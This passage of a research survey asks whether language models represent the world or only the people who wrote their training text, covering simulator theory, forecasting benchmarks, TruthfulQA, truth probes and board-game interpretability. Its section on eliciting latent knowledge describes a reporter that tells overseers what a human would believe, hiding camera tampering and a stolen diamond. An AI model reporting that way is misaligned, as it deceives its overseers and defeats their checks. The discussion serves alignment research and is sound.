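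janus has an answer to the charge of infidelity, which is that someone who has guessed the wrong laws of physics can still run a simulation with them, and the simulation will just diverge from reality. That rescues the word "simulator", but only by giving up any assurance that the simulation is accurate.

The most important objection here is that a network can predict a process's output without running the process. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, points out that the internet probably contains lists in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Suppose a line begins with 8,633. Its author started with 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it. It could multiply pairs of primes, as the author did, until one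 pair gave the right product, but this would be hopeless for very large primes. To predict such text well, a model may need abilities that the author didn't use.

A critic commenting on *Simulators* made a similar point about acting. An actor in a historical film thinks about the period and about which scenes will be hard to perform, and the character does neither. The critic also noted that language models draw on more knowledge than any living person has, so no single author could be the process they simulate.

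Most defenders accept all this but deny that it conflicts with the view. One compares language models to GraphCast, a DeepMind system that learned to forecast the weather from past weather and, unlike conventional forecasting programs, doesn't calculate the physics of the atmosphere. Another claims only that base models imitate a process's outputs, not that they imitate the process itself. This seems the most defensible version of the view. But it makes no claim about what the network represents, so it leaves open whether the network models authors, the world or neither.

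### Where the facts would be

The simulation objective has no term for truth, but it can still reward knowledge of the world. janus gives the example of the year in a timestamp, which depends more on the date than on anyone's goals. Some defenders of the simulator view argue that it is a mistake to ask whether GPT knows a fact, because only particular simulacra know things and no prompt is a neutral way to ask.

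Shanahan and colleagues, however, explain honest mistakes by incorrect information in the weights, which suggests a store of information that many characters could draw on. The simulator view is compatible with a network that keeps one record that birds are animals and adjusts it when a conspiracy theorist is writing. It is also compatible with a network that keeps separate records of what scientists and conspiracy theorists write about birds, with neither marked as true. Both networks could produce the same forum post, but altering what they had stored about birds could distinguish them. Changing a shared record should affect the scientist's answers, the satirist's jokes and the conspiracy theorist's remarks about power lines, whereas changing a separate record could affect only one of them.

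## How much of the world must a text predictor model beyond its authors?

In Andreas's account of how people write a corpus, the world affects the text only through what authors believe. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, argue that a very good predictor would need to model the world those authors live in as well as the authors themselves. They compare training data to camera footage, drawing on a thought experiment about a program that predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the footage may look as if nothing had happened. To predict the footage in general, the program needs a model of the camera and anything that might affect it, including people who are not yet in the picture.

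For a language model, the "camera" is everything that turns the world into training data, including the people who post things on the internet and the software that collects, filters and tokenizes what they post. Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a large model predicts this data by simulating one author at a time, because what people write depends heavily on the world around them. For example, a football reporter's habits help predict how she will describe a goal, but not whether a goal was scored.

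A predictor has to infer the reporter's belief that there was a goal, as it does in the weather diaries, and for that it needs to know how football matches tend to go. This is true even if the belief is part of her state of mind, so that a complete model of her would cover it.

Some knowledge of the world improves a text predictor's predictions much more than other knowledge. Suppose a student's lab report reads, "We dropped the steel ball from 20 meters, and it landed after", and the next token is a number of seconds to one decimal place. A predictor that gives every figure from 1.0 to 9.9 the same probability has a loss of 6.5 bits. A predictor that has learned how things fall might give 2.0 a probability of 0.8, and its loss is then 0.3 bits if 2.0 comes next. Air resistance would add only about a hundredth of a second, so also modeling the air would improve the prediction very little.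 Learning that some students write down the textbook answer regardless of their measurements would help more.

Hubinger and colleagues expect such diminishing returns in general. They think a model will probably simulate a writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and more distant things only roughly. They present this view as one hypothesis among several, since a language model could instead be a loose collection of rules of thumb. Their argument is about what a highly capable predictor would need, so it doesn't show how much of the world any particular network models.

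### Results that nobody chose

Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* adds cases in which the text depends more on what happened than on the writer. Honest scientists write the results section of a paper but don't choose the results. A news story reports a day's events, which perhaps nobody was smart enough to predict. The journalist knows the outcome before she starts writing, but a predictor given only the first paragraph has to forecast it.

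Predicting a mistake can also draw on knowledge that the person making it lacks. When someone misremembers a date and writes the wrong one, a model can better predict the error if it represents both the right date and how people tend to get it wrong, for instance by mixing up two events. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who correctly guesses which errors a person will make and includes them in her performance, though she need not be prone to them herself.

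Readers objected that the essay moves from a claim about the training task to a claim about what GPTs are. Yudkowsky ends by calling GPTs predictors and not simulators, but his examples concern only what would lower the loss. Training would reward a network for factoring even the largest products in his list of primes, but no network is likely to manage it, so the loss on those lines will stay high. In the comments he endorsed a more modest reading, that the training task still rewards improvement after a model reaches human ability. This seems right, and it also applies to knowledge of the world. Training still rewards knowing facts that the author of a text didn't know in advance, but a network may never learn them.

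### What a person would say and what will happen

Richard Sutton denies that predicting text produces a model of the world. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Patel suggested to him that emulating trillions of tokens of internet text requires building one. Sutton replied that people have a model of the world and that language models only mimic people. In his view, language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

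Sutton's second complaint is that language models have no ground truth. A system that learns from experience can check its predictions against what happens and correct itself, but nothing in a chatbot's setup defines the right thing to say. Sutton concludes that what a chatbot learned from text can't even count as prior knowledge, because prior knowledge has to be a first guess about some truth.

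Patel pointed out that a language model will predict how a user is likely to respond if you ask it to. Sutton granted that it would answer well, but said that an unexpected response wouldn't surprise it or lead it to change. Patel then asked whether a model doesn't do exactly that when it predicts the next token and updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds.

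That answer fits a chatbot writing its own replies, but not the training of a base model. A base model trained on the transcript of this interview has to predict Sutton's answers as well as Patel's questions, and the training program compares each prediction with the word that came next. So there is a ground truth about the text, and for some texts it is also a ground truth about events. Predicting Wednesday's front page means predicting what some journalists will say, but if they are reporting Tuesday's election, it is hard to do that well without also predicting who won.

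Sutton has a stronger case when he says that language models don't learn from surprises after training, since their parameters normally stay fixed. But a system can predict events without learning from them, as a printed tide table does. Language models also adapt within a single text. Patel mentioned that they sometimes abandon a wrong approach partway through a math problem and start again, and the models that Balcells and colleagues tested became better at predicting an unfamiliar process as they read thousands of tokens of its output.

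Patel also replied that text gives a model reasonable first guesses, which it can improve through experience. He said companies had already given language models the goal of solving math problems, and one model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton didn't think this applied to the physical world. He argued that mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the world by acting.

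*Why We Need World Models for AGI* makes a similar distinction between seeing and doing, and tests it with FLUX, a new game whose rules are written in ordinary language. The researchers turned the rules into a simulator and used reinforcement learning to train agents in it. These agents won about 79 percent of their games, while leading language models that worked only from text won about 11 percent, partly because they lost track of the state of the game and attempted illegal moves. This is some evidence for Sutton's side. But the agents had practiced the game and could see its exact state, so the comparison doesn't show whether the language models did worse because they lacked a world model or because they lacked practice. The written rules also contained enough information to build the simulator.

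### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tests more directly the claim that language models can't predict what will happen. If an event happens after a model's training data ends, no author in that data can have reported its outcome.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a seasonal competition, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won it for the first time on September 5, 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Inc. Russia identifies the winner as a bot called laertes and the runner-up as a system from the London startup Mantic. The questions included the price of crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship.

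The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters, however. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing AI companies, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well:

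| Tournament | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The professionals have stayed ahead in every tournament, but in 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion about its own benchmark in July 2026. However, the institute had last collected forecasts from superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems.

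Some of this success may come from knowing what other people think. About half of the debate over ForecastBench concerns questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, where a crowd has already put a probability on the event. Dominus (2026) notes that the benchmark gives forecasters this probability as a market price. By August 11 it had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 had done worse than the price they received. None had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. A system could do very well on these questions by copying the price, without knowing anything about the events.

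The benchmark's other questions are harder to explain that way. Software generates them from records such as economic statistics and share prices, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems caught up with superforecasters on them in May 2026. It adds that these questions suit language models because much of the work is looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before. Mantic also points to cases in which its system disagreed with the crowd. Inc. Russia reports that Mantic's system gave Abelardo de la Espriella about a 40 percent chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, while the average entrant gave him about 30 percent, and he won. One such case is very weak evidence, and a company will pick its successes.

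Still, the record is hard to reconcile with the claim that systems based on language models can't predict what will happen. It is much weaker evidence about base models, because developers have added so much to the systems that compete. Metaculus enters its own bots, which all receive the same prompt. According to Metaculus, the prompt casts the model as a professional forecaster at a job interview, supplies the date and many paragraphs of recent news, and includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The best of these bots in spring 2026 combined a news service with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model with extensive post-training. Other teams add more. One company's agent read election results in Amharic from PDFs that Ethiopia's election board had published, according to Telling the Future, and some developers reward their models for forecasts that turn out well.

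Any of these additions could account for the accuracy. The news contains information that the training data could not have included, and post-training may have changed how the system uses it. Even the prompt fits Sutton's description, since it in effect has the model predict what a professional forecaster would say. If professionals forecast well, a model that predicts what they would say will also predict events.

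Sutton's objection also still has some force for forecasts about the effects of actions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in late 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one party wins the election, how likely is a stock market crash?) than on ordinary ones in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. Experts at the institute believed the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best people.

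### Asking a base model about the future

The test is hard to run properly. Suppose we give a base model without search the opening of a news story dated after its training data ends, and see whether it gets the event right. The model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. All the training documents with future dates were fiction, speculation or mistakes, so a good predictor could reasonably treat the new story as another of these. If it then invents an event, we haven't learned what it would predict about real events.

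Hubinger and colleagues looked for signs of this in early GPT-3.5 models, which had some post-training. They asked one model to judge whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, and it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But its judgments were erratic. It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. They concluded, with little confidence, that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They suggest training on documents in order of date, so that a model always predicts text newer than anything it has seen, or attaching a reliable date and web address to every document. A base model trained either way would test Sutton's claim more fairly.

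AI systems will write a growing share of future text, so a model predicting what a research forum will publish in 2050 may have to predict what AI systems will post there. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this for safety reasons, since an accurate prediction of a hostile system's output would itself be harmful. They add that the problem can arise even when the prompt has no future date. If it presents a breakthrough that no person is likely to have made by now, a good predictor may assign a higher probability to an AI author than to a human one. Predicting such text would require modeling AI systems and how they respond to the world, as well as modeling people.

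### Averaging out mistakes

A predictor can also do better than everyone who wrote its training data without having learned anything that none of them knew. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, demonstrated this with chess. If k players are equally likely to face any position x, the lowest cross-entropy loss belongs to the average of their probabilities for each move y:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

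A program that samples its moves from this average can't outperform the best player, because its expected result in any set of positions is the average of the players' results. But it can if it picks the most likely move. Suppose one player specializes in openings, another in the middle of the game and a third in endings. Each always finds the single best move in their own phase and chooses at random among 30 legal moves elsewhere. If the phases are equally common, each player finds the best move 36 percent of the time. The average also gives the best move a probability of 36 percent in every position, but it gives each of the other moves only about 2 percent, so a program that always picks the most likely move would play perfectly.

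The temperature setting controls how a program chooses among the network's options. At a temperature of 1, it samples from the network's probabilities, and as the temperature approaches 0, it almost always picks the most likely option. Using a low temperature amounts to taking a vote among the players, which cancels out mistakes that only a few of them make.

Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on human chess games from Lichess. The networks were given only the written moves and the result, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both played at around 1500. Most of the benefit of the low temperature came from a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players move reasonably well until they make a serious blunder, and that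 they blunder in different places.

A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training data varied less in common positions. They suggest that stronger players' mistakes are less random, so a vote removes fewer of them. Votes among forecasting bots have similar limits, since adding voters doesn't help if they are worse or share the same errors. In the summer tournament that Wilson analyzed, the ten best bots together scored −0.26 against the professionals, but all 274 together scored −12.08.

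For common openings, the network's knowledge could be purely of chess players rather than of chess, since a table of how often people chose each move would be enough to pick the most popular one. But by about the fifteenth move, most positions don't appear in the data. The network has to estimate what players would do there, and it can hardly do that without representing something about where the pieces are. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's activations, the plot reflected both which side was ahead and who was playing. That is only suggestive, and experiments that read the board position from a network's activations address the question more directly.

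The network therefore seems to need some knowledge of the game to predict the players, but whether the most likely move is a good one depends on the players. Zhang and colleagues stress that they have evidence of fewer errors, but not of new ideas that a human expert couldn't have had. When most people make the same mistake, a vote makes that mistake more frequent. On the forum where nine in ten writers say that birds are robots, a model would produce that claim nine times in ten at a temperature of 1 and every time at a temperature near 0.

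## How can a model of the world be told apart from a model of the text's sources?

Most of what people write about everyday matters is right, so when a language model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", the answer fits a model of the world and a model of informed people equally well. Exams don't separate the two either, since examiners mostly choose questions on which informed people agree. To tell the two apart, researchers need cases in which a model of the world and a model of informed people would predict different answers.

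### Three probabilities for one coin

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, argue that researchers often confuse the distribution of strings, the distribution of events and the best single response when they treat a model's output probabilities as its estimates of how likely things are. Their example is a coin that lands heads more than half the time.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and people post their results online. Everyone who gets heads posts it, but only half of those who get tails do. On average, 100 tosses will produce 60 posts reporting heads and 20 reporting tails, so 75 percent of the posts report heads. A base model that fits these posts perfectly will therefore continue "I tossed the coin and got" with heads 75 percent of the time, although the coin lands heads only 60 percent of the time. For guessing the result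 of an unseen toss, the best policy is to answer "heads" every time, which is right 60 percent of the time. Guessing heads at random 60 percent of the time, and tails otherwise, would be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time.

So a model could reasonably give "heads" a probability of 0.75, 0.6 or 1, depending on the prompt. Wagner and Abend point out that if the text establishes that the writer saw the toss and always reports faithfully, the distribution of strings matches the distribution of events. If the writer has to guess but knows the coin's bias, a rational writer always says heads, so an ideal model of that writer's text would give "heads" a probability of 1. Neither an output of 1 nor an output of 0.75 therefore means that the model has the coin's bias wrong.

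Wagner and Abend think the best way to get a model's probability for an event is to have the model state it in words. This avoids some of the confusion, but "60 percent" is also text, and a model could produce it because that is what people who have tested the coin write.

### Green bananas

The missing reports of tails are an example of reporting bias, which means that people don't mention things as often as they happen. The standard real example, which Wagner and Abend also use, is the color of bananas. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow because readers already assume it. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books.

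Paik and colleagues had people rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colors. They then compared these ratings with counts of phrases like "green banana" and with the predictions of GPT-2 and other language models of the time. The models' predictions followed the counts more closely than they followed the ratings.

*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on larger models. With five worked examples in the prompt, the smallest version of Google's PaLM still followed the counts more closely than the human ratings (correlations of 0.62 and 0.53). The largest version followed the human ratings more closely (0.66, compared with 0.60 for the counts). For objects with one typical color, the largest GPT-3 chose the right color 82 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for always choosing the object's most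 frequent color in the books.

A good model of text would also answer "yellow", so this may not be a switch from modeling text to modeling the world. The prompt began "It is known that most bananas have the color", and people who write that go on to name the normal color. Counts of neighboring words don't capture this pattern. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, suggesting that larger models may have learned how people use words like "most", or may remember longer passages that state the typical color. The result is therefore evidence against a crude model of text, but not against a good model of authors.

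Word frequency also still influences newer models. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether such models could judge if one sentence follows from another, and found that they made more mistakes when frequency patterns no longer favored the right answer.

### Where the world and the text part

Text can come apart from the world at several points between the fact and the page:

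| Case | The facts | What the writer believes | What the writer writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | Breaking a mirror has no effect on luck | It brings bad luck | "You will have seven years of bad luck" |
| Outdated belief | The shop closed last month | It is still open | "Open until six" |
| Lie | The car has done 120,000 miles | The same | "Only 60,000 miles" |
| Fiction | Sherlock Holmes never existed | The same | "Holmes lit his pipe" |
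| Reporting bias | The bananas are yellow | The same | "I bought some bananas" |
| Unwritten fact | Two villages are 41 miles apart | Nobody has a view | Nothing |

Lies and fiction can show that a network does more than store what people write, but they can't show whether it models the facts or the writer's beliefs. A liar knows the truth, so a network could encode the car's real mileage just by modeling the seller's mind. Misconceptions and outdated beliefs can distinguish the two because the writer is wrong. Unwritten facts are a stronger test because there is no belief to copy, but they must be facts the network could work out from other training data, such as a description of where each village is.

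Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, the best-known collection of misconceptions, to provoke what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are likely in the training text. They contrast these with ordinary failures to learn. GPT-3, for example, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643), a mistake that nothing in its training rewarded. A larger model should fit the text better, and so make fewer arithmetic mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods.

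The results mostly fit this pattern. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model avoided false statements on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Lin and colleagues had dropped questions from an initial batch if GPT-3 consistently got them right, so some of the errors may have had other causes, such as odd wording.

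The trend suggests that larger models had become better at predicting superstitious authors, but it doesn't show that they lacked the facts. The effect of prompts doesn't show that they had the facts, either. Different prompts changed how often GPT-3 avoided falsehoods, but not how often its answers were both true and informative. "No comment" counted as truthful, so the prompts that reduced falsehoods may mainly have made its answers more evasive.

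TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a post announcing a revised version, reported that the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now often scored highest. But those models had gone through post-training, so their scores don't show whether a large base model would still repeat superstitions about bad luck.

The multiple-choice answers also contained clues to which one was correct. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 percent on the original version without seeing the questions. On the revised version, which offers one true and one false answer, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, could still pick the true one 68.9 percent of the time without the question, using six features such as the number of negations and the length of the answer. They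 concede that "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that test questions have leaked into training data (contamination).

Even a perfect version of TruthfulQA would be a limited test of what models represent. Lin and colleagues supported each true answer with a source, often a Wikipedia page, so somebody had already written the truth down, and a model could answer correctly by imitating the people who debunk superstitions.

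### Crossing truth with endorsement

A better design varies what is true and what the speaker thinks independently. Suppose a network is reading a post by somebody who believes that birds are robots, and researchers train a probe on its activations to sort statements into true and false. The probe might be picking up the facts, or it might be picking up what this speaker would endorse:

| | Speaker endorses it | Speaker rejects it |
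|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Birds sit on power lines." Both readings predict "true". | "Birds hatch from eggs." Facts: "true". Speaker: "false". |
| **False** | "Birds are robots." Facts: "false". Speaker: "true". | "Birds are a kind of fish." Both readings predict "false". |

Only the statements about eggs and robots can distinguish the two readings, and such statements are rare in ordinary text. If the speaker is right about 95 percent of the statements in a test, a probe that tracks only the speaker's opinions will score 95 percent as a detector of truth. If the test has equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the same probe will score 50 percent, no better than guessing, and it will be wrong wherever the speaker is wrong. Researchers should therefore report the results for each kind separately. A network might also encode both the facts and the speaker's opinions, so one probe could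 track the facts across all four kinds while another tracked the opinions.

Researchers have used this kind of design with models playing historical figures. They can also create the rare combinations by training a model on deliberately false documents.

The table doesn't separate "true" from "what most people would say", because hardly anyone believes that birds are robots. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that critics of truth probes have worried that a probe may detect how common a belief is, or what somebody mentioned in the text would think. Ruling this out requires statements that both the speaker and most other people get wrong. For instance, many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. If the speaker is one of them, a probe that still marks the claim as false can't be tracking what the speaker or the majority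 believes, but it could be tracking what doctors write.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Somebody always has to decide which statements go in the "true" row, and that person relies on what informed people have concluded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, discusses the general form of this problem. Hubinger and colleagues took their thought experiment about a camera in a vault from this report.

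In the report's version, an AI system guards a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, takes a proposed plan of action and predicts what a camera will show. People watch the predicted footage and approve the plans that seem to end well. Under some plans, the diamond is gone but a camera that has been tampered with still shows it. The predictor has to represent the missing diamond and the tampering somehow, although nobody can see either in the footage.

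The obvious remedy is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train the reporter on simple cases in which people can be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. The two give the same answer in every case that people can judge correctly, so they have the same loss and the training data doesn't favor either. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice, in which case the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone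 and the human simulator would report that it is there.

Human labeling mistakes give a human simulator a better training score than a direct translator. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 980.

Christiano and colleagues consider improving the training data by having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that simulates an observer who thinks of only three others will now get the answer wrong, but a reporter that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred, will get it right. This second reporter would fail only if the tampering relied on something that no person understands, such as an unknown physical effect in the camera's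 chips, and in that case no person could supply the correct label.

Another idea is to keep the data and favor reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center objects that a reporter could use this state as a source of random numbers. The reporter would work out which situations a person would consider possible and use the state to pick one at random, so its answers would depend on the state without revealing what the state represents.

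This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails, and they don't claim that training would produce a human simulator. They find it plausible that the most natural way to answer would be to translate an understanding the predictor already has. They conclude that we can't tell from the checked answers which reporter we have.

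The same reasoning applies to a probe that researchers train on statements they know to be true. The probe may have found how the network encodes facts, or how it encodes what an informed person would say. Unlike the owner of the vault, someone studying today's language models can invent a small world, keep its true state to herself, and train a network only on what limited or unreliable observers report about it. She can then use the true state for labels that none of those observers could have supplied.

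### What a decisive test needs

Any convincing test has to include cases in which the facts differ from the writer's beliefs, and enough of them to rule out the possibility that the network represents common opinion instead of the facts. But this only shows what the network encodes. To find out whether it uses the information, researchers have to intervene on its activations.

Schouten and colleagues used pairs of statements about a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". They shifted a network's representation of one statement along the direction their probe associated with truth, then checked where the related statement lay along that direction. They concluded that such directions help cause the network's inference from one statement to the other. But the network couldn't see the picture, so the experiment concerned what it does with claims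 in a text. It doesn't show that the directions track the world independently of what somebody has asserted.

A sharper intervention would use two people who watch the same coin toss, with the text establishing that one always tells the truth and the other always lies. If a network encodes that the coin landed heads and uses this to predict both reports, then changing the encoded result to tails should switch the predicted honest report from "heads" to "tails" and the predicted lie from "tails" to "heads". An intervention that only made the word "tails" more likely would push both predictions toward "tails". Changing what the network encodes about one person's honesty should reverse the prediction for that person's report and leave the other unchanged.

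The test should also go beyond what any author knew. Suppose that hikers in different places each write down the compass direction in which they see smoke. None of them knows where the fire is, and no text gives its location. But two directions from known positions are enough to locate it, and a network that had computed the location could predict what another hiker would report from somewhere else. If a probe can recover the location, and moving the encoded location shifts the predicted directions by the right angles, the network can't be copying a belief that one of the hikers held. Adding a hiker whose compass always reads ten degrees too high would let the test separate a model of the world from a model of the source, because a good predictor would then need both the fire's true location and the error in the compass.

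A negative result would be harder to interpret, since a small network might fail only because it can't do the geometry. Describing a success as the simulation of an imaginary author who knows where the fire is would still mean that the network models the world, because the network itself would have to locate the fire to simulate that author.

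## Do networks encode the state of the world, the author, or both?

Board games are close to the invented world needed for the test with the hikers. A game record lists the moves but doesn't show the board, and a program can compute the true position after every move, which gives researchers labels for their probes. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed training language models on chess for this reason and tested them with simple prompts, and researchers later examined activations.

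### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs change color. A disc's color can therefore depend on moves made all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it no rules, only a token for each square where a player can put a disc. In games it had not seen, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. When they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was only 0.02 percent, so memorized games can't explain its accuracy.

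A linear probe got more than 20 percent of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more powerful probe got only 1.7 percent wrong, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until this probe's output showed a different color for one disc. With this change, the network's predicted moves fit the altered board, averaging 0.12 errors per position instead of 2.68. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, so the predictions didn't depend only on memorized continuations of familiar positions.

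The linear probe had failed because of its labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75 percent to 99.6 percent. Adding the "mine" direction for a square to the activations changed the predicted moves as if the disc there had changed sides.

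Under this code, a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, even though the board stays the same when the turn passes. The network therefore encodes the world relative to whoever moves next, which isn't yet a model of the players. The "author" of these games is a program that picks moves at random, without beliefs or aims, so a network that already represents the board has little left to learn about the program.

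Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games. Its top prediction was illegal 5 percent of the time, and the more powerful probe misclassified 9 percent of the squares. The model's predictions depended on many discs that did not affect whether a move was legal, which makes sense if it was predicting the moves of people who were trying to win.

More recent work supports the original finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. But the encoded board doesn't explain all of Othello-GPT's predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Near the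 end, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the complete board. Editing the encoded board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and the shortcut.

### Board and player in one network

In games between humans, the players also differ in ability. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million chess games from Lichess. As in *Transcendence*, the networks learned only from the written record of the games, predicting it one character at a time. The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time. In a random sample of 100 games, every game had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network couldn't have been copying memorized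 games.

To read the board, Karvonen trained a linear probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe had 13 options, since a square is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece from either side. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that were not in the network's training data and tested them on another 10,000.

Karvonen used players' Elo ratings, which are based on past results, as the measure of skill. A probe that estimated White's rating between turns 25 and 35 was off by an average of 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the ratings lay between 1550 and 1900, so even an uninformative probe would have a fairly small error. Karvonen therefore trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, because the results would be easier to interpret.

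The larger network gave these results:

| | Board | Player's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probe | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy on an untrained network | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| Where the probe works well | By layer 12 of 16 | Best at the last layer |
| Intervention | Erase a piece | Add a "high skill" vector |
| Effect | Legal moves on the altered board rise from 40.5% to 92.0% | Wins from randomized positions rise from 16.7% to 43.2% |

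For the board intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, leaving the written moves unchanged. After the subtraction, 92 percent of the network's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece. Most had been illegal on that board before, typically because the network moved the missing piece. The subtraction also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

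Karvonen computed a skill vector by subtracting the network's average activations over 2,000 games by weak players from its average activations over 2,000 games by strong players. The network then played against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the network's win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, but subtracting it reduced the win rate to 11.9 percent.

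The largest improvement came in games that began with 20 random moves, which the network usually lost. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of these games as played by weak players. Karvonen suggests that the network was predicting how weak players would continue, and that adding the vector restored some of the network's existing ability. If so, the vector worked much like the request for a super-smart character that janus quotes.

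Karvonen also suggests that the network computes the board state and the possible moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate affects which move the last layers select. This fits the view that the facts and the author jointly determine the next token. It is also one of the clearest cases of a single network encoding and using both.

Chess players can see the whole board, however, so a probe that recovers the position also recovers what both players believe it to be. The experiment shows that the network computes something the text never states, but not that it would represent a fact the players did not know. Battleship would test that better, because neither player can see the other's ships.

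The skill vector may also control the quality of moves in general, whichever player makes them. Two opponents can differ in skill, and if the network models them as two authors, researchers should be able to raise its estimate of White's skill and improve White's predicted moves without improving Black's. Karvonen added the vector at every character of the game record, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network represents each player's skill separately.

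### Places and dates

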